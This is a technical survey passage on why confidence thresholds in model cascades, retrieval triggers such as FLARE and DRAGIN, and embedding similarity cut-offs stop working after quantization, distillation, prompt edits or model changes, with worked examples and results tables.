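The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true probabilities of the answers, averaged over questions. The proof assumes that the probabilities add up to 1 over the candidate answers, that the threshold is chosen without looking at the new question, and that an ideal model's scores would not cluster around any value, whatever error the real model makes.

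This version makes no assumption about how B came from A, so it can apply to a quantized model, but it is too loose to be very useful. With f = 1 and a KL of 0.02 for each model, each ε is 0.22, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 46%. Limiting the loss to 5 points would require a KL of about 0.0003 for each model. A deployer also can't compute KL exactly, because nobody knows the true probabilities.

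Coverage also measures something different from the accepted-answer error rate. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10 and a wrong one 0.60, and quantization raises only the wrong answer's probability, to 0.85. A system that returns every candidate with a probability of at least 0.10 includes the right answer both before and after quantization, but a gate with a threshold of 0.80 goes from escalating the question to accepting the wrong answer.

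Dubey and Huo also measured coverage with the original threshold, but they rounded only the final scores. They used 914 high-school exam questions, averaged scores from four sites and aimed for 90% coverage. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, rounding the scores to 8 bits did not detectably change coverage, while rounding them to 4 bits lowered it by 0.7 points. A version of their limit on the loss, estimated from the density near the threshold, was 5.7 points. Rounding scores for transmission therefore seems fairly harmless, but rounding the weights affects every step of the calculation that produces the scores.

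Yang and colleagues come closer to testing a gate on a quantized model. They gave eight models passages and questions from the SQuAD 2.0 dataset and asked whether each passage contained the answer. The system treats a question as answerable if the model gives that option a probability above 0.5. This cut-off stays the same after quantization, so the experiment shows what happens when a fixed threshold is applied to scores from new weights.

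When GPTQ used Wikipedia articles as its sample text, the 4-bit models disagreed with the originals on 25.5% of decisions, and the share of questions they treated as answerable shifted by an average of 22.7 percentage points. Yang and colleagues then chose sample text in which three quarters of the examples had been difficult for the original model to decide. Disagreement fell to 15.0% and the average shift to 10.0 points.

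Llama-3.2-1B accounts for most of the remaining change. Without it, the disagreement with the better sample text was 6.4% and the shift was 0.9 points. Comparing the averages with and without Llama-3.2-1B implies that it changed about three quarters of its decisions. But it can't explain the whole problem with the Wikipedia text. Even if its share had moved by the maximum of 100 points, the shares of the other seven models would still have moved by nearly 12 points on average.

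These results suggest that the same cut-off can work well with one 4-bit version of a model and badly with another. They don't show the error rate of a tuned gate, because nobody tuned the 0.5 cut-off. That cut-off is also where probabilities are most sensitive to small changes in the logits. A gate at 0.80 should be somewhat less sensitive, unless many of its scores are close to the threshold. A company that quantizes its own model knows when to check its threshold, but customers of a hosted model may have to infer a change of precision from the outputs.

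### Why a student need not inherit good calibration

Distillation replaces the weights entirely. In the standard method, which Dubey and Huo also use, the developer gives a teacher and a student the same text and trains the student to reduce the divergence between their probabilities:

KL = Σ t ln(t / q)

Here t is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is zero only when the two models agree exactly. The formula does not include the right answer, so training rewards the student for matching the teacher whether or not the teacher is well calibrated. If answers that the teacher scores at 0.90 are right only 60% of the time, a student that matches the teacher exactly will be overconfident by the same amount.

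A student model is usually too small to reproduce its teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher gives option A a probability of 0.95 on half of a set of questions and 0.65 on the other half, and the student can't distinguish the two halves. The student matches the teacher best by giving A the average, 0.80, on every question. If the teacher was calibrated, the student is too, because A is right 80% of the time overall. But a threshold of 0.90 that accepted half the questions with the teacher accepts none with the student.

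Averaging can also remove overconfidence. Suppose there are two options, and the teacher gives A a probability of 0.90 on half the questions and B a probability of 0.90 on the rest, but is right only 60% of the time. A student that can't tell the halves apart gives each option 0.50 and is right half the time, whichever it picks. The student is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same on every question, so a threshold can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

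The result also depends on which teacher outputs are used to train the student. Many vendors do not return logprobs, so a developer may have only the teacher's text. If the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and always writes its most likely answer, every training example for that question will contain that answer, and the student learns to give it a probability close to 1. If the developer samples from the teacher at a temperature of 1, about 70% of the examples will contain that answer, and the student can learn the original probability.

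A student matches its teacher best on the kind of text it was trained on. Dubey and Huo tested this with small artificial models. When some inputs were up to four times as common in use as in the training text, the student's divergence from the true probabilities rose from 0.303 to 0.371. Four times as much training text brought it back to 0.304. A company that distils a model on public text and then uses it on customer emails may see a similar mismatch.

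### A teacher's threshold on its student

Suppose a teacher model answers 60% of questions correctly, its student answers 40% correctly, and the gate accepted half of all questions when the teacher was running. If the student's confidence scores are lower than the teacher's, the old threshold escalates more questions.

Lowering the threshold until the gate accepts half of the answers again could raise the error rate among those it accepts. If the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the 50 answers accepted from every 100 questions could all be right when they came from the teacher. The student answers only 40 of every 100 questions correctly, so at least 10 of its 50 accepted answers would be wrong, an error rate of at least 20%. Only labelled examples can show whether any threshold makes the student good enough to use.

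In simulations, Dubey and Huo distilled 480 small artificial students and applied a threshold tuned on one student to the others. The effects were fairly mild, with average coverage staying within 3 points of the 90% target. But these students came from the same kind of training and differed mainly in the amount of data and the precision of the teachers' outputs, so the test is closer to retraining a student with the same method than to replacing a teacher with a student.

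In the same simulations, individual decisions changed more than overall coverage did. A student with a quarter of the divergence disagreed roughly half as often with an ideal model about whether to include the right answer. The net change in coverage fell by almost three quarters, because many disagreements cancelled out. Quantization had a similar effect when it changed answers but left accuracy level.

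### Comparing the two shifts

For quantization, we can compare confidence with accuracy using Yang and colleagues' results on the six multiple-choice datasets. The average confidence in the table is a rough calculation from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 80.5% | 72.3% | 8.2 points |
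| 4-bit NF4 | 79.7% | 69.5% | 10.2 points |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 76.7% | 68.8% | 7.9 points |

Both 4-bit versions had lower average confidence than the original models, so the most likely effect of keeping an old threshold after quantization is a higher escalation rate and a higher bill. Accuracy fell too, so the deployer can't assume that the answers still accepted are as reliable as before. With NF4, accuracy fell further than confidence, which is more dangerous because the gate keeps accepting answers that have become less reliable.

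The evidence on quantization comes mostly from multiple-choice questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Larger models may be less affected. Proskurina and colleagues found that the differences between original and quantized models generally shrank as models grew, and Khan and T's larger model changed fewer answers after quantization than their smaller one. Yang and colleagues leave stated confidence and long answers to future work. A model that states its confidence in round numbers might keep writing "90" after quantization, or switch to "85" on many questions at once.

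Whether distillation raises or lowers confidence probably depends on how the developer trains the student. A student that can't make some of its teacher's distinctions may become less confident, while one trained on its teacher's most likely answers could easily become more confident. Dubey and Huo's simulations measured coverage, not average confidence, so they don't show which effect is more common. Vendors of small commercial models may also post-train a model after distilling it, and customers can't test the two steps separately.

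## What does a prompt change do to the scores?

Changing the prompt can break a threshold even though the model's weights stay the same. Salem and colleagues, who also refitted thresholds at different precisions, tested this on the same ARC-Challenge science questions. They tuned a threshold under a default prompt to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. They then kept that threshold while switching to other prompts, including one with formal academic phrasing and one that asked the model to reason step by step.

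With Qwen3-4B, the formal wording barely mattered, but the reasoning prompt raised the error rate to 20.3%, twice the limit. Refitting the threshold on examples from the reasoning prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%. The model then answered only 36.0% of the questions, so a cascade with this gate would escalate the other 64.0%.

| Model and prompt | Error rate, old threshold | Share answered, old threshold | Error rate, refitted | Share answered, refitted |
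|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, default | 7.3% | 86.9% | 7.3% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 6.7% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, default | 7.7% | 72.9% | 7.7% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, formal | 9.9% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 4.3% | 52.5% | 7.5% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, default | 7.3% | 52.1% | 7.3% | 52.1% |
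| Gemma-3-4B, formal | 6.2% | 50.4% | 7.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, reasoning | 4.8% | 35.4% | 7.1% | 46.0% |

The same reasoning prompt made the Llama and Gemma gates stricter, so a developer who tested it only on Llama would have thought it safe. The formal wording was riskier for Llama. Its error rate averaged 9.9%, so close to the 10% limit that many trials probably exceeded it. When Salem and colleagues gave Qwen a harder mix of questions in a separate test, its error rate also averaged 9.9%, and 47% of trials exceeded 10%.

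In the refitted columns, which compare the prompts at similar error rates, all three gates answered fewer questions with the reasoning prompt than with the default one, and more with the formal prompt. The smaller differences may not mean much, because with the default prompt Gemma answered 52.1% of the questions here but 29.4% of the same questions in the paper's main test.

### Why Qwen's errors rose

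Salem and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the reasoning prompt, which they say spreads the model's probability more widely and so lowers its confidence even when it is right. They say this makes the old threshold too permissive, but lower scores make a fixed threshold stricter. Lower confidence would explain why the gate accepted fewer answers, but not why more of them were wrong.

Counting the answers per 1,000 questions shows the problem:

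| Qwen3-4B | Accepted answers | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 869 | 63 |
| Reasoning prompt, old threshold | 674 | 137 |
| Reasoning prompt, refitted threshold | 360 | 24 |

If every score had fallen and every answer had stayed the same, all 674 accepted answers would have come from the original 869. At most 63 of them would have been wrong, so the error rate could not have exceeded 9.4%.

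Reordering the scores also can't explain the 137 errors on its own. Under the default prompt, Qwen got 12.6% of the questions wrong with no threshold, or 126 per 1,000. Under the reasoning prompt, the gate accepted 137 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, so some right answers must have become wrong. The margin is small, and the 12.6% figure varied by about 1.3 points between random halves of the data. But if the answers had stayed the same, the gate would have had to accept practically every wrong answer while rejecting more than 300 right ones, which is hard to believe.

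The reasoning prompt therefore probably lowered Qwen's accuracy and gave many of the new errors high scores. Of the 314 answers that passed the old threshold but not the refitted one, about 113 (36%) were wrong.

One possible cause is when the program reads the score. Salem and colleagues use the model's probabilities for the answer options, but they do not specify whether the model wrote out its reasoning first. With a reasoning prompt, the model tends to begin with an explanation. If the program reads the option probabilities before that explanation, they reflect a guess made without reasoning, when the model was not about to name an option. A developer who adds "think step by step" to a classifier should check where in the output the program reads the score.

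For Llama, a general fall in confidence fits the numbers much better. The gate went from accepting 729 answers, 56 of them wrong, to accepting 525, 23 of them wrong. Salem and colleagues suggest that the reasoning prompt improved accuracy for Llama and Gemma by moving probability toward the right answers. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the refitted gates, which answered fewer questions than before at about the same error rate.

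### Changed answers and changed scores

A new prompt can change the answer, the score a given answer receives, or both. The two effects need separate measurements because rewording often changes answers too. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models the same questions with ten instructions that differed only in phrasing, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The models always chose the most likely token, so sampling did not add variation.

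On the TriviaQA question set, 88% of the prompts led to an answer with the same meaning as the default prompt's answer. On PopQA, the hardest set for the models, only 64% did. As with quantization, a gate would probably have escalated many of the changed answers anyway.

Kim and Kang isolated the second effect by keeping each answer fixed. Changing the text before the answer altered the ranking of the token scores as well as their average:

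| Text before the answer | Average AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" | 0.568 |
| The same, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the model's reply | 0.549 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.721 |
| The question with an instruction to give a guess and its probability | 0.757 |

The third value follows from the paper's comparison with stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. AUROC rose between the first row and the last in all 20 combinations of model and question set. This means the order of the scores changed, so moving the threshold could not fully correct for it.

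Most of the improvement came with the instruction to give a short guess, and asking for a probability added little. This is probably because a chat model without that instruction tends to begin with a full sentence. A bare name or date then gets a low probability because of its style, even if the model would consistently give the same name or date in a full sentence.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a prompt edit on a working gate. A live system scores each answer under the prompt that produced it, but Kim and Kang often scored answers under a different prompt. The last two rows of the table are closer to a realistic edit, because both prompts ask for a short answer. Between them, the token score's ECE changed by 0.113 on average and its AUROC by 0.050. An ECE change of that size could still make an old threshold unsuitable.

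The design does, however, match one shortcut. To save money after a prompt change, a developer might keep the old labelled answers and only recompute their scores under the new prompt. Kim and Kang compared the same model's answers to two different prompts. When they scored both sets under the prompt that asks for a probability, the answers written under that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than the others. A threshold tuned on recomputed scores for old answers would therefore probably be too low for live ones, and the gate would accept too many answers.

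### Does asking for confidence change the token probabilities?

A developer whose gate already uses token confidence might edit the prompt to also ask the model to state its confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this request changes the token probabilities. They ran models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, with and without the request.

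| Models | Average token confidence with the request | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Pre-trained only, first prompt | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Pre-trained only, second prompt | 0.596 | 0.617 |

The request made no detectable difference to the instruction-tuned models, which most deployers use. It lowered the pre-trained models' confidence by two to five points without changing their accuracy, so an old threshold would escalate somewhat more of their answers.

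The two studies mostly agree, even though Kim and Kang found much larger shifts. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the model had to reply with one of a few options with or without the confidence request, so the form of the answer was already fixed. When Kim and Kang switched to multiple choice, the change in ECE was at most 0.057 for four of their five models. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B, whose ECE changed by 0.148 on one question set and 0.343 on the other.

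Zhang and colleagues' figures are also averages over many questions, so individual scores could have moved in both directions and cancelled out, as they did in some of the quantization tests. If a developer adds a confidence request to a multiple-choice classifier, average token confidence will probably stay about the same with most models, but some decisions may still change.

### Is stated confidence stable when the wording changes?

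Studies seem to disagree sharply about how much stated confidence depends on the prompt. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found almost no agreement between the confidence models stated when asked in different ways. They tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. The models stated their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing.

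| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

Before running the study, Ghosh and colleagues set 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The formats fell short partly because the numeric scores were bunched together. Of the 15,000 numeric scores, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which left little variation for any other format to match.

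Some of the responses also contradicted each other, which bunching does not explain. In the answer-or-pass format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0. A model with a probability p of being right gains p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average by answering, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of at least 90.

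*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) found the opposite with much more capable models. Kale studied how models decide to search the web and used stated confidence as a possible trigger. To check that the scores were stable, Kale varied the prompt on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that the scores were highly consistent.

Xia and colleagues also found that stated confidence varied very little across their ten phrasings. For each question, they took the standard deviation of the scores from the prompts that gave an equivalent answer, then averaged it over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was about 0.01 to 0.02 for stated confidence and 0.05 to 0.06 for a score based on the answer's token probabilities.

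The results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Ghosh and colleagues replaced the scale and used small models, one of which had no instruction tuning. Xia and colleagues kept the question and changed a few words of the instruction, and their models ranged from 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. A light rewording usually has little effect on stated confidence, while a new answer format can produce an almost unrelated score. Model size probably matters too, because Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence was generally steadier across the ten phrasings in larger models.

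A score can also be steady without being informative. A model that wrote "95" after every answer would be perfectly steady across prompts. In Xia and colleagues' tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.66 on the four question sets, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 for the less steady token score. Stated confidence was steadier on average, but in two of the paper's examples its standard deviation across the ten prompts was 0.5, the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answers had the same meaning.

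### Tone, examples and the style of the answer

Some prompt edits that look irrelevant to confidence can raise it. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the task and measured how they affected the confidence, from 0 to 10, stated by three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One approving remark was "Your last answer was perfect," and an irrelevant one described talking to a toaster about philosophy.

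| Added text | Average stated confidence | Correlation with token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match the model's internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark, even criticism, raised the average. Asking the model to report its real probabilities did not help, since it produced no significant change (last row).

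When scores bunch on a few values, a small average increase can move many answers across a threshold. If the models wrote only whole numbers, the 0.38-point increase after approval could come from 38% of answers moving up by one point. If all of those moved from 8 to 9 and the threshold was 9, the escalation rate would fall by 38 percentage points. In a chat product, the prompt often includes earlier messages, so a user's praise or complaints might shift the scores even when the developer hasn't edited the prompt.

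Worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect when they include confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues found that very high scores in the examples pushed the models' own scores toward 8, 9 and 10. Giving two examples the same score made the models' scores bunch together. The best results came from example scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6. A developer who replaces the examples to improve accuracy may therefore also change the confidence scores.

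Stated confidence also depends on how the model words a correct answer. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer. Kim and Kang had models rate two of these forms, the main reference answer and the first alternative. The models' confidence was 0.114 higher for the reference answer on average, and 0.152 higher when the two forms differed. A prompt edit that only changes answer style, for example by asking for full official names, could therefore shift stated confidence without changing accuracy.

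### Why a high correlation does not protect a threshold

Researchers often report the stability of a score as a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation does not show whether an old threshold still works, because adding ten points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

Suppose ten answers have these stated confidences before and after a prompt change, and the gate escalates anything below 80:

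| | Scores | Answers escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 82, 85, 88, 90 | 6 |
| New prompt | 70, 75, 80, 82, 85, 88, 92, 95, 98, 100 | 2 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the escalation rate falls from 60% to 20%. The gate now accepts the four answers that used to score 70, 72, 75 and 78. If the old scores were calibrated, about a quarter of such answers are wrong. Raising the threshold to 90 would restore the original decisions.

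Xia and colleagues' measure would also look reassuring here. The two scores for each answer are ten points apart, so their standard deviation is 0.05, about the same as the paper's average for token scores. The effect of a spread that size on the escalation rate depends on which way the scores move. In the earlier example with 10,000 questions and a 30% escalation rate, lowering every score by five points would raise the rate to 40%, and raising them all by five points would lower it to about 24%. If half the scores rose by five points and half fell by five, the rate would be about 32%.

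A correlation below 1 means that decisions can change even when the scores have not shifted overall. Suppose the scores under both prompts follow the same bell-shaped distribution, with a correlation of ρ, and the threshold is in the middle. The share of answers that fall on different sides of the threshold under the two prompts is

arccos(ρ) / π

| Correlation | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
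| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.60 | 30% |
| 0.126 | 46% |
| 0 | 50% |

Two formats that barely met Ghosh and colleagues' minimum of 0.60 could therefore disagree on nearly a third of a gate's decisions. Some of that disagreement would occur even without a prompt change, because a model can rate the same answer differently when asked again.

A low correlation between the scores from two prompts can be harmless. If a model scores every answer between 90 and 100 under both prompts, the two sets of scores may be uncorrelated, but a threshold of 80 accepts every answer both times. Most of the numeric scores in Ghosh and colleagues' study were in that range. A threshold of 80 would have accepted nearly the same answers after any rewording that kept the scores there, and it would have caught few errors under either prompt.

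## Do thresholds that control retrieval fail in the same way?

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt before the model answers. A retrieval trigger decides whether to search, usually from the model's uncertainty about its own answer, and a similarity cut-off decides which documents are close enough to the question to keep. Both can fail silently after an update, as a cascade's gate can. A cascade that escalates too often wastes money but still gets its answers from the strong model, whereas a system that searches too often also fills its prompts with irrelevant text, which can turn right answers into wrong ones.

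### How FLARE decides when to search

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, a method that writes an answer one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, the model drafts each new one without any documents. The system keeps the draft if every token's probability is at least a threshold θ. Otherwise, it searches for documents, using the draft with its least likely tokens removed as the query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its prompt.

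Jiang and colleagues used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and chose θ for each task using development examples. They used 0.8 for three tasks and 0.4 for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need common sense. On StrategyQA, the model got 72.9% right with no documents and 68.6% with a single search at the start. FLARE reached 77.3%, but its accuracy fell when it searched for more than about half of the sentences.

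Because one unlikely token is enough to start a search, a small change in the token probabilities can greatly change how often FLARE searches. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, each with the same independent chance of falling below θ:

| Chance that a token falls below θ | Sentences that trigger a search |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 3% | 46% |
| 10% | 88% |

An update that sharpens the probabilities, as post-training can, moves the system up this table, so it searches less and keeps more sentences the model wrote from memory. If an update flattens the probabilities instead, the system moves down the table and searches for sentences it used to accept.

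DRAGIN, a later method (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024), scores each token by multiplying its entropy by the largest attention weight it gets from any token after it. The attention weight measures the token's influence on the rest of the text. DRAGIN ignores common words such as "the" and searches when a token's score exceeds a threshold. On a set of two-step questions, the chosen threshold was 0.6 for Llama-2-13B-chat, 1.0 for Llama-2-7B-chat and 1.2 for Vicuna-13B, which is also fine-tuned from a Llama model.

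Those differences may make keeping an old threshold look riskier than it is. When Su and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 on Llama-2-13B-chat, the share of exactly correct answers stayed between 29.3% and 30.4%. Similarly, *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) found that a higher uncertainty threshold reduced searching with little loss of accuracy. In systems like these, a shift in the scores would mainly change how often they search. But both tests kept the same model, so they don't show what happens when an update also reorders the scores.

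### The same trigger on different models

FLARE's original thresholds did not carry over to Llama 2. In *Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), FLARE worked poorly with the chat models, and a new search found the best thresholds to be 0.006 for the 7B model and 0.02 for the 13B. If the models always generated their most likely token, a probability below 0.006 would be extremely rare, so the best setting may have nearly switched off the retrieval trigger. The test questions also differed, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap.

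Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, give a more direct comparison. Their trigger averages the entropy of the first 20 tokens of a draft and searches if the average exceeds a threshold. They report results at a threshold of 0.80 for two models on two sets of factual questions:

| Questions and model | Searches | Accuracy with trigger | Never searching | Always searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
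| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.8% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 74.4% | 80.8% | 67.6% |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4% | 22.4% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.0% | 28.8% | 35.2% | 24.8% |

If a developer had moved this trigger from Qwen to Llama, it would have gone from searching on one in 36 TriviaQA questions to searching on 52.4% of them, and the answers would have been worse than with no search. Searching on a random 52.4% of the questions would have given about 73.9% accuracy, so on Llama the trigger was barely better than chance at choosing when to search.

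Wang and colleagues attribute the extra searches to lower entropy in sharper models. But lower entropy would put fewer drafts above a fixed threshold, so the system would search less. Llama's early tokens must have had higher entropy on many questions, perhaps because it varies how it begins an answer. The small gains in the table are also uncertain, because another of the paper's triggers searched on only 0.1% of Llama's TriviaQA questions yet scored 3 points above never searching. So few searches could change accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so something else must differ between the runs. The 6.4-point loss on Llama is larger than that discrepancy and is consistent with the harm from always searching.

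FLARE did no better in the same study. With θ at 0.5, it searched on 98% to 100% of questions for both models, so it no longer worked as a trigger. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that FLARE and DRAGIN searched far more often than triggers trained to decide when to search, and gave worse answers. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) shows cases of the opposite failure, in which DRAGIN searched only after the model had written several wrong tokens, or never searched.

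### One cut-off on stated confidence, two opposite failures

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, shows both failures with the same answers. Three models answered each question with no documents and again after one, two and three searches, stating their confidence each time. Chhikara saved everything, then worked out what a system would have done if it answered as soon as confidence reached 0.7 and searched otherwise, up to three times. The comparison used the raw scores and then corrected ones, which a map fitted on labelled examples had brought closer to the models' real accuracy. On 1,852 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages:

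| Model | Searches per question, raw scores | Right, raw scores | Searches per question, corrected scores | Right, corrected scores | Right after three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.07 | 42.1% | 2.44 | 46.3% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.44 | 70.7% | 1.43 | 78.7% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.42 | 60.9% | 1.40 | 75.9% | 87.5% |

Mistral's raw confidence scores were so high that the system almost never searched, and it got barely half as many questions right as it would have with three searches. With corrected scores, the system searched about 35 times as often but answered only 55.7% of the questions, because confidence often stayed below 0.7 even after the third search. On a harder set, it made 2.92 searches per question and answered 7.3%. Apart from ties, the correction kept the scores in the same order, so these changes came only from the change in scale.

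The gap between 42.1% and 83.0% is probably larger than a live system would see, because Chhikara made sure the documents included passages containing the answer. Each search also adds text to the prompt, which can change the scores, a problem that a cascade does not have. Chhikara fitted the correction on answers given without documents, and by the third search the corrected scores were worse calibrated than the raw scores for all three models.

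### Why a similarity cut-off belongs to one embedding model

A similarity cut-off uses scores from an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the question's vector a and the document's vector b:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but each model tends to use only part of that range. Users of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 report scores between about 0.7 and 1.0. Its successors, the text-embedding-3 models, give the same texts much lower scores. The blog post *Embeddings similarity threshold* compared every pair of the words "apple", "orange", "Facebook", "Jamaica" and "Australia". The similarity averaged about 0.85 with ada-002 and 0.43 with the text-embedding-3 models.

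In this invented example, a customer asks about a refund for a broken item, and the scores roughly follow those ranges:

| Document | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds for damaged goods | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| How to return an item | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Claims for delivery damage | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Shop opening hours | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Company history | 0.73 | 0.15 |

A cut-off of 0.79 keeps the three useful documents with the older model and nothing with the newer one. The language model then answers without any retrieved documents, and no call returns an error. A cut-off of 0.30 works with the newer model but would keep all five documents if the developer switched back to the older one.

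A user of OpenAI's forum kept a cut-off of 0.79 after moving to text-embedding-3-large and got no hits (*Query embedding threshold evaluation with curbing dimension*). Another developer, assessing a move to text-embedding-3-small in March 2026, lowered a cut-off from 0.7 to 0.2. The old and new models also ranked that developer's queries differently, so no new cut-off could restore all the old decisions.

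The range of scores depends partly on how the developers trained the model. E5, an open embedding model, gives scores of about 0.7 to 1.0, which a reply on its page attributes to a training temperature of 0.01. Training divides the similarities by this temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lead of 0.05 becomes 5 and makes the better document e^5, or about 148, times as likely as the other. The model can therefore separate good matches from bad ones during training without spreading its scores out. With E5, a cut-off of 0.45, which the blog post suggests for OpenAI's newer models, would keep practically every document.

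A similarity cut-off can also stop working when the collection grows, even if the embedding model stays the same. Each extra document is another chance for an irrelevant text to score above the cut-off. If a store of eight items produces a false match for 5% of queries, and false matches are independent across items, a store of 80 produces one for about 40% of queries (1 − 0.95^10). Raising the cut-off to compensate loses real matches. In *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026), a cut-off retuned at each size to allow 5% false alarms found 71% of the relevant memories among eight items, but only 8% among 2,048.

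Keeping the five best documents regardless of score avoids the problem of differing score scales, but returns five documents even when none is relevant. One forum user suggested combining this limit with a low cut-off that rejects clearly irrelevant text. That cut-off would still need checking after a change of model.

### What quantization does to a retriever

Quantizing an embedding model can change which document ranks first. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of several text and image models to 4 bits. The image models changed 3% to 6% of their answers when used as classifiers, but 42% to 46% of their top results when used for retrieval. Among the text models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B changed its top document for 21.3% of queries.

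The usual quality measure, nDCG@10, fell much less, by 3.1% for the 8B model. It gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the first ten. Yet among queries whose top document had been relevant, 15.6% lost that document from first place. An average over queries hides such losses because other queries improve. For example, the larger version of CLIP, a model that matches captions to images, put the right image first for 59.8% of captions before quantization and 59.1% after it, although 24.6% of its top results had changed. About 6.5% of captions lost the right image from first place and 5.7% gained it.

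Many of these changes did not clearly make the results worse. When Zhou and colleagues checked 6,578 changed top results against human relevance labels, 14.6% replaced a relevant document with one not marked relevant, and 11.5% did the reverse. Most of the others swapped two documents that nobody had labelled. Even a harmless swap can change what the user reads. In a test with 2,255 questions, the researchers quantized only the model that embeds the question, and 24% to 32% of the final answers changed, though accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. With the simplest quantization method, 106 answers went from right to wrong and 70 from wrong to right.

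As with answer options, the top document is safe from being overtaken by the runner-up if it leads by at least twice the largest rounding error. Classifiers usually have a wide lead because training compares the right class with every other class. Training for retrieval compares a relevant document with only a sample of the others, so the top two in a large collection can be almost tied. The typical lead was 5.7 times the safe minimum in classification and 0.08 times that minimum in retrieval.

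These results concern rankings, but a similarity cut-off can fail even when the ranking stays the same. If quantization lowered every score by 0.04, the document that scored 0.33 in the refund example would drop to 0.29, below the cut-off of 0.30.

### Trusting only a clear lead

Zhou and colleagues propose deciding whether to trust a quantized model's top result by comparing its lead over the runner-up with a stored gap. To set the gap, the developer runs the original and quantized models on unlabelled queries. For each query, the developer measures how far quantization moved the quantized model's top document relative to each other document, and records the largest move in the top document's favour as S.

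Suppose documents A and B originally score 0.71 and 0.69, and quantization changes their scores to 0.69 and 0.71. B now leads by 0.02, but it gained 0.04 relative to A, so S is at least 0.04. Whenever the top document changes, the new leader started behind the old one, so its lead is smaller than its gain relative to the old leader, and therefore smaller than S. If the lead after quantization is at least S, the top document must be unchanged.

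The system can't compute S for a live query without running the original model, so it uses a high value from the calibration queries. With 99 queries and an error level α of 10%, the stored gap is the 90th smallest S. (The paper describes counting from the largest, but its thresholds rise as α falls, which fits counting from the smallest.) If live queries resemble the calibration queries, the chance that a result has changed and the system still accepts it is at most α.

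| Task | α | Stored gap | Results accepted | Accepted results that had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 10% | 0.174 | 85.2% | 1.47% |
| Text retrieval | 10% | 0.085 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Text retrieval | 1% | 0.139 | 4.8% | 0% |

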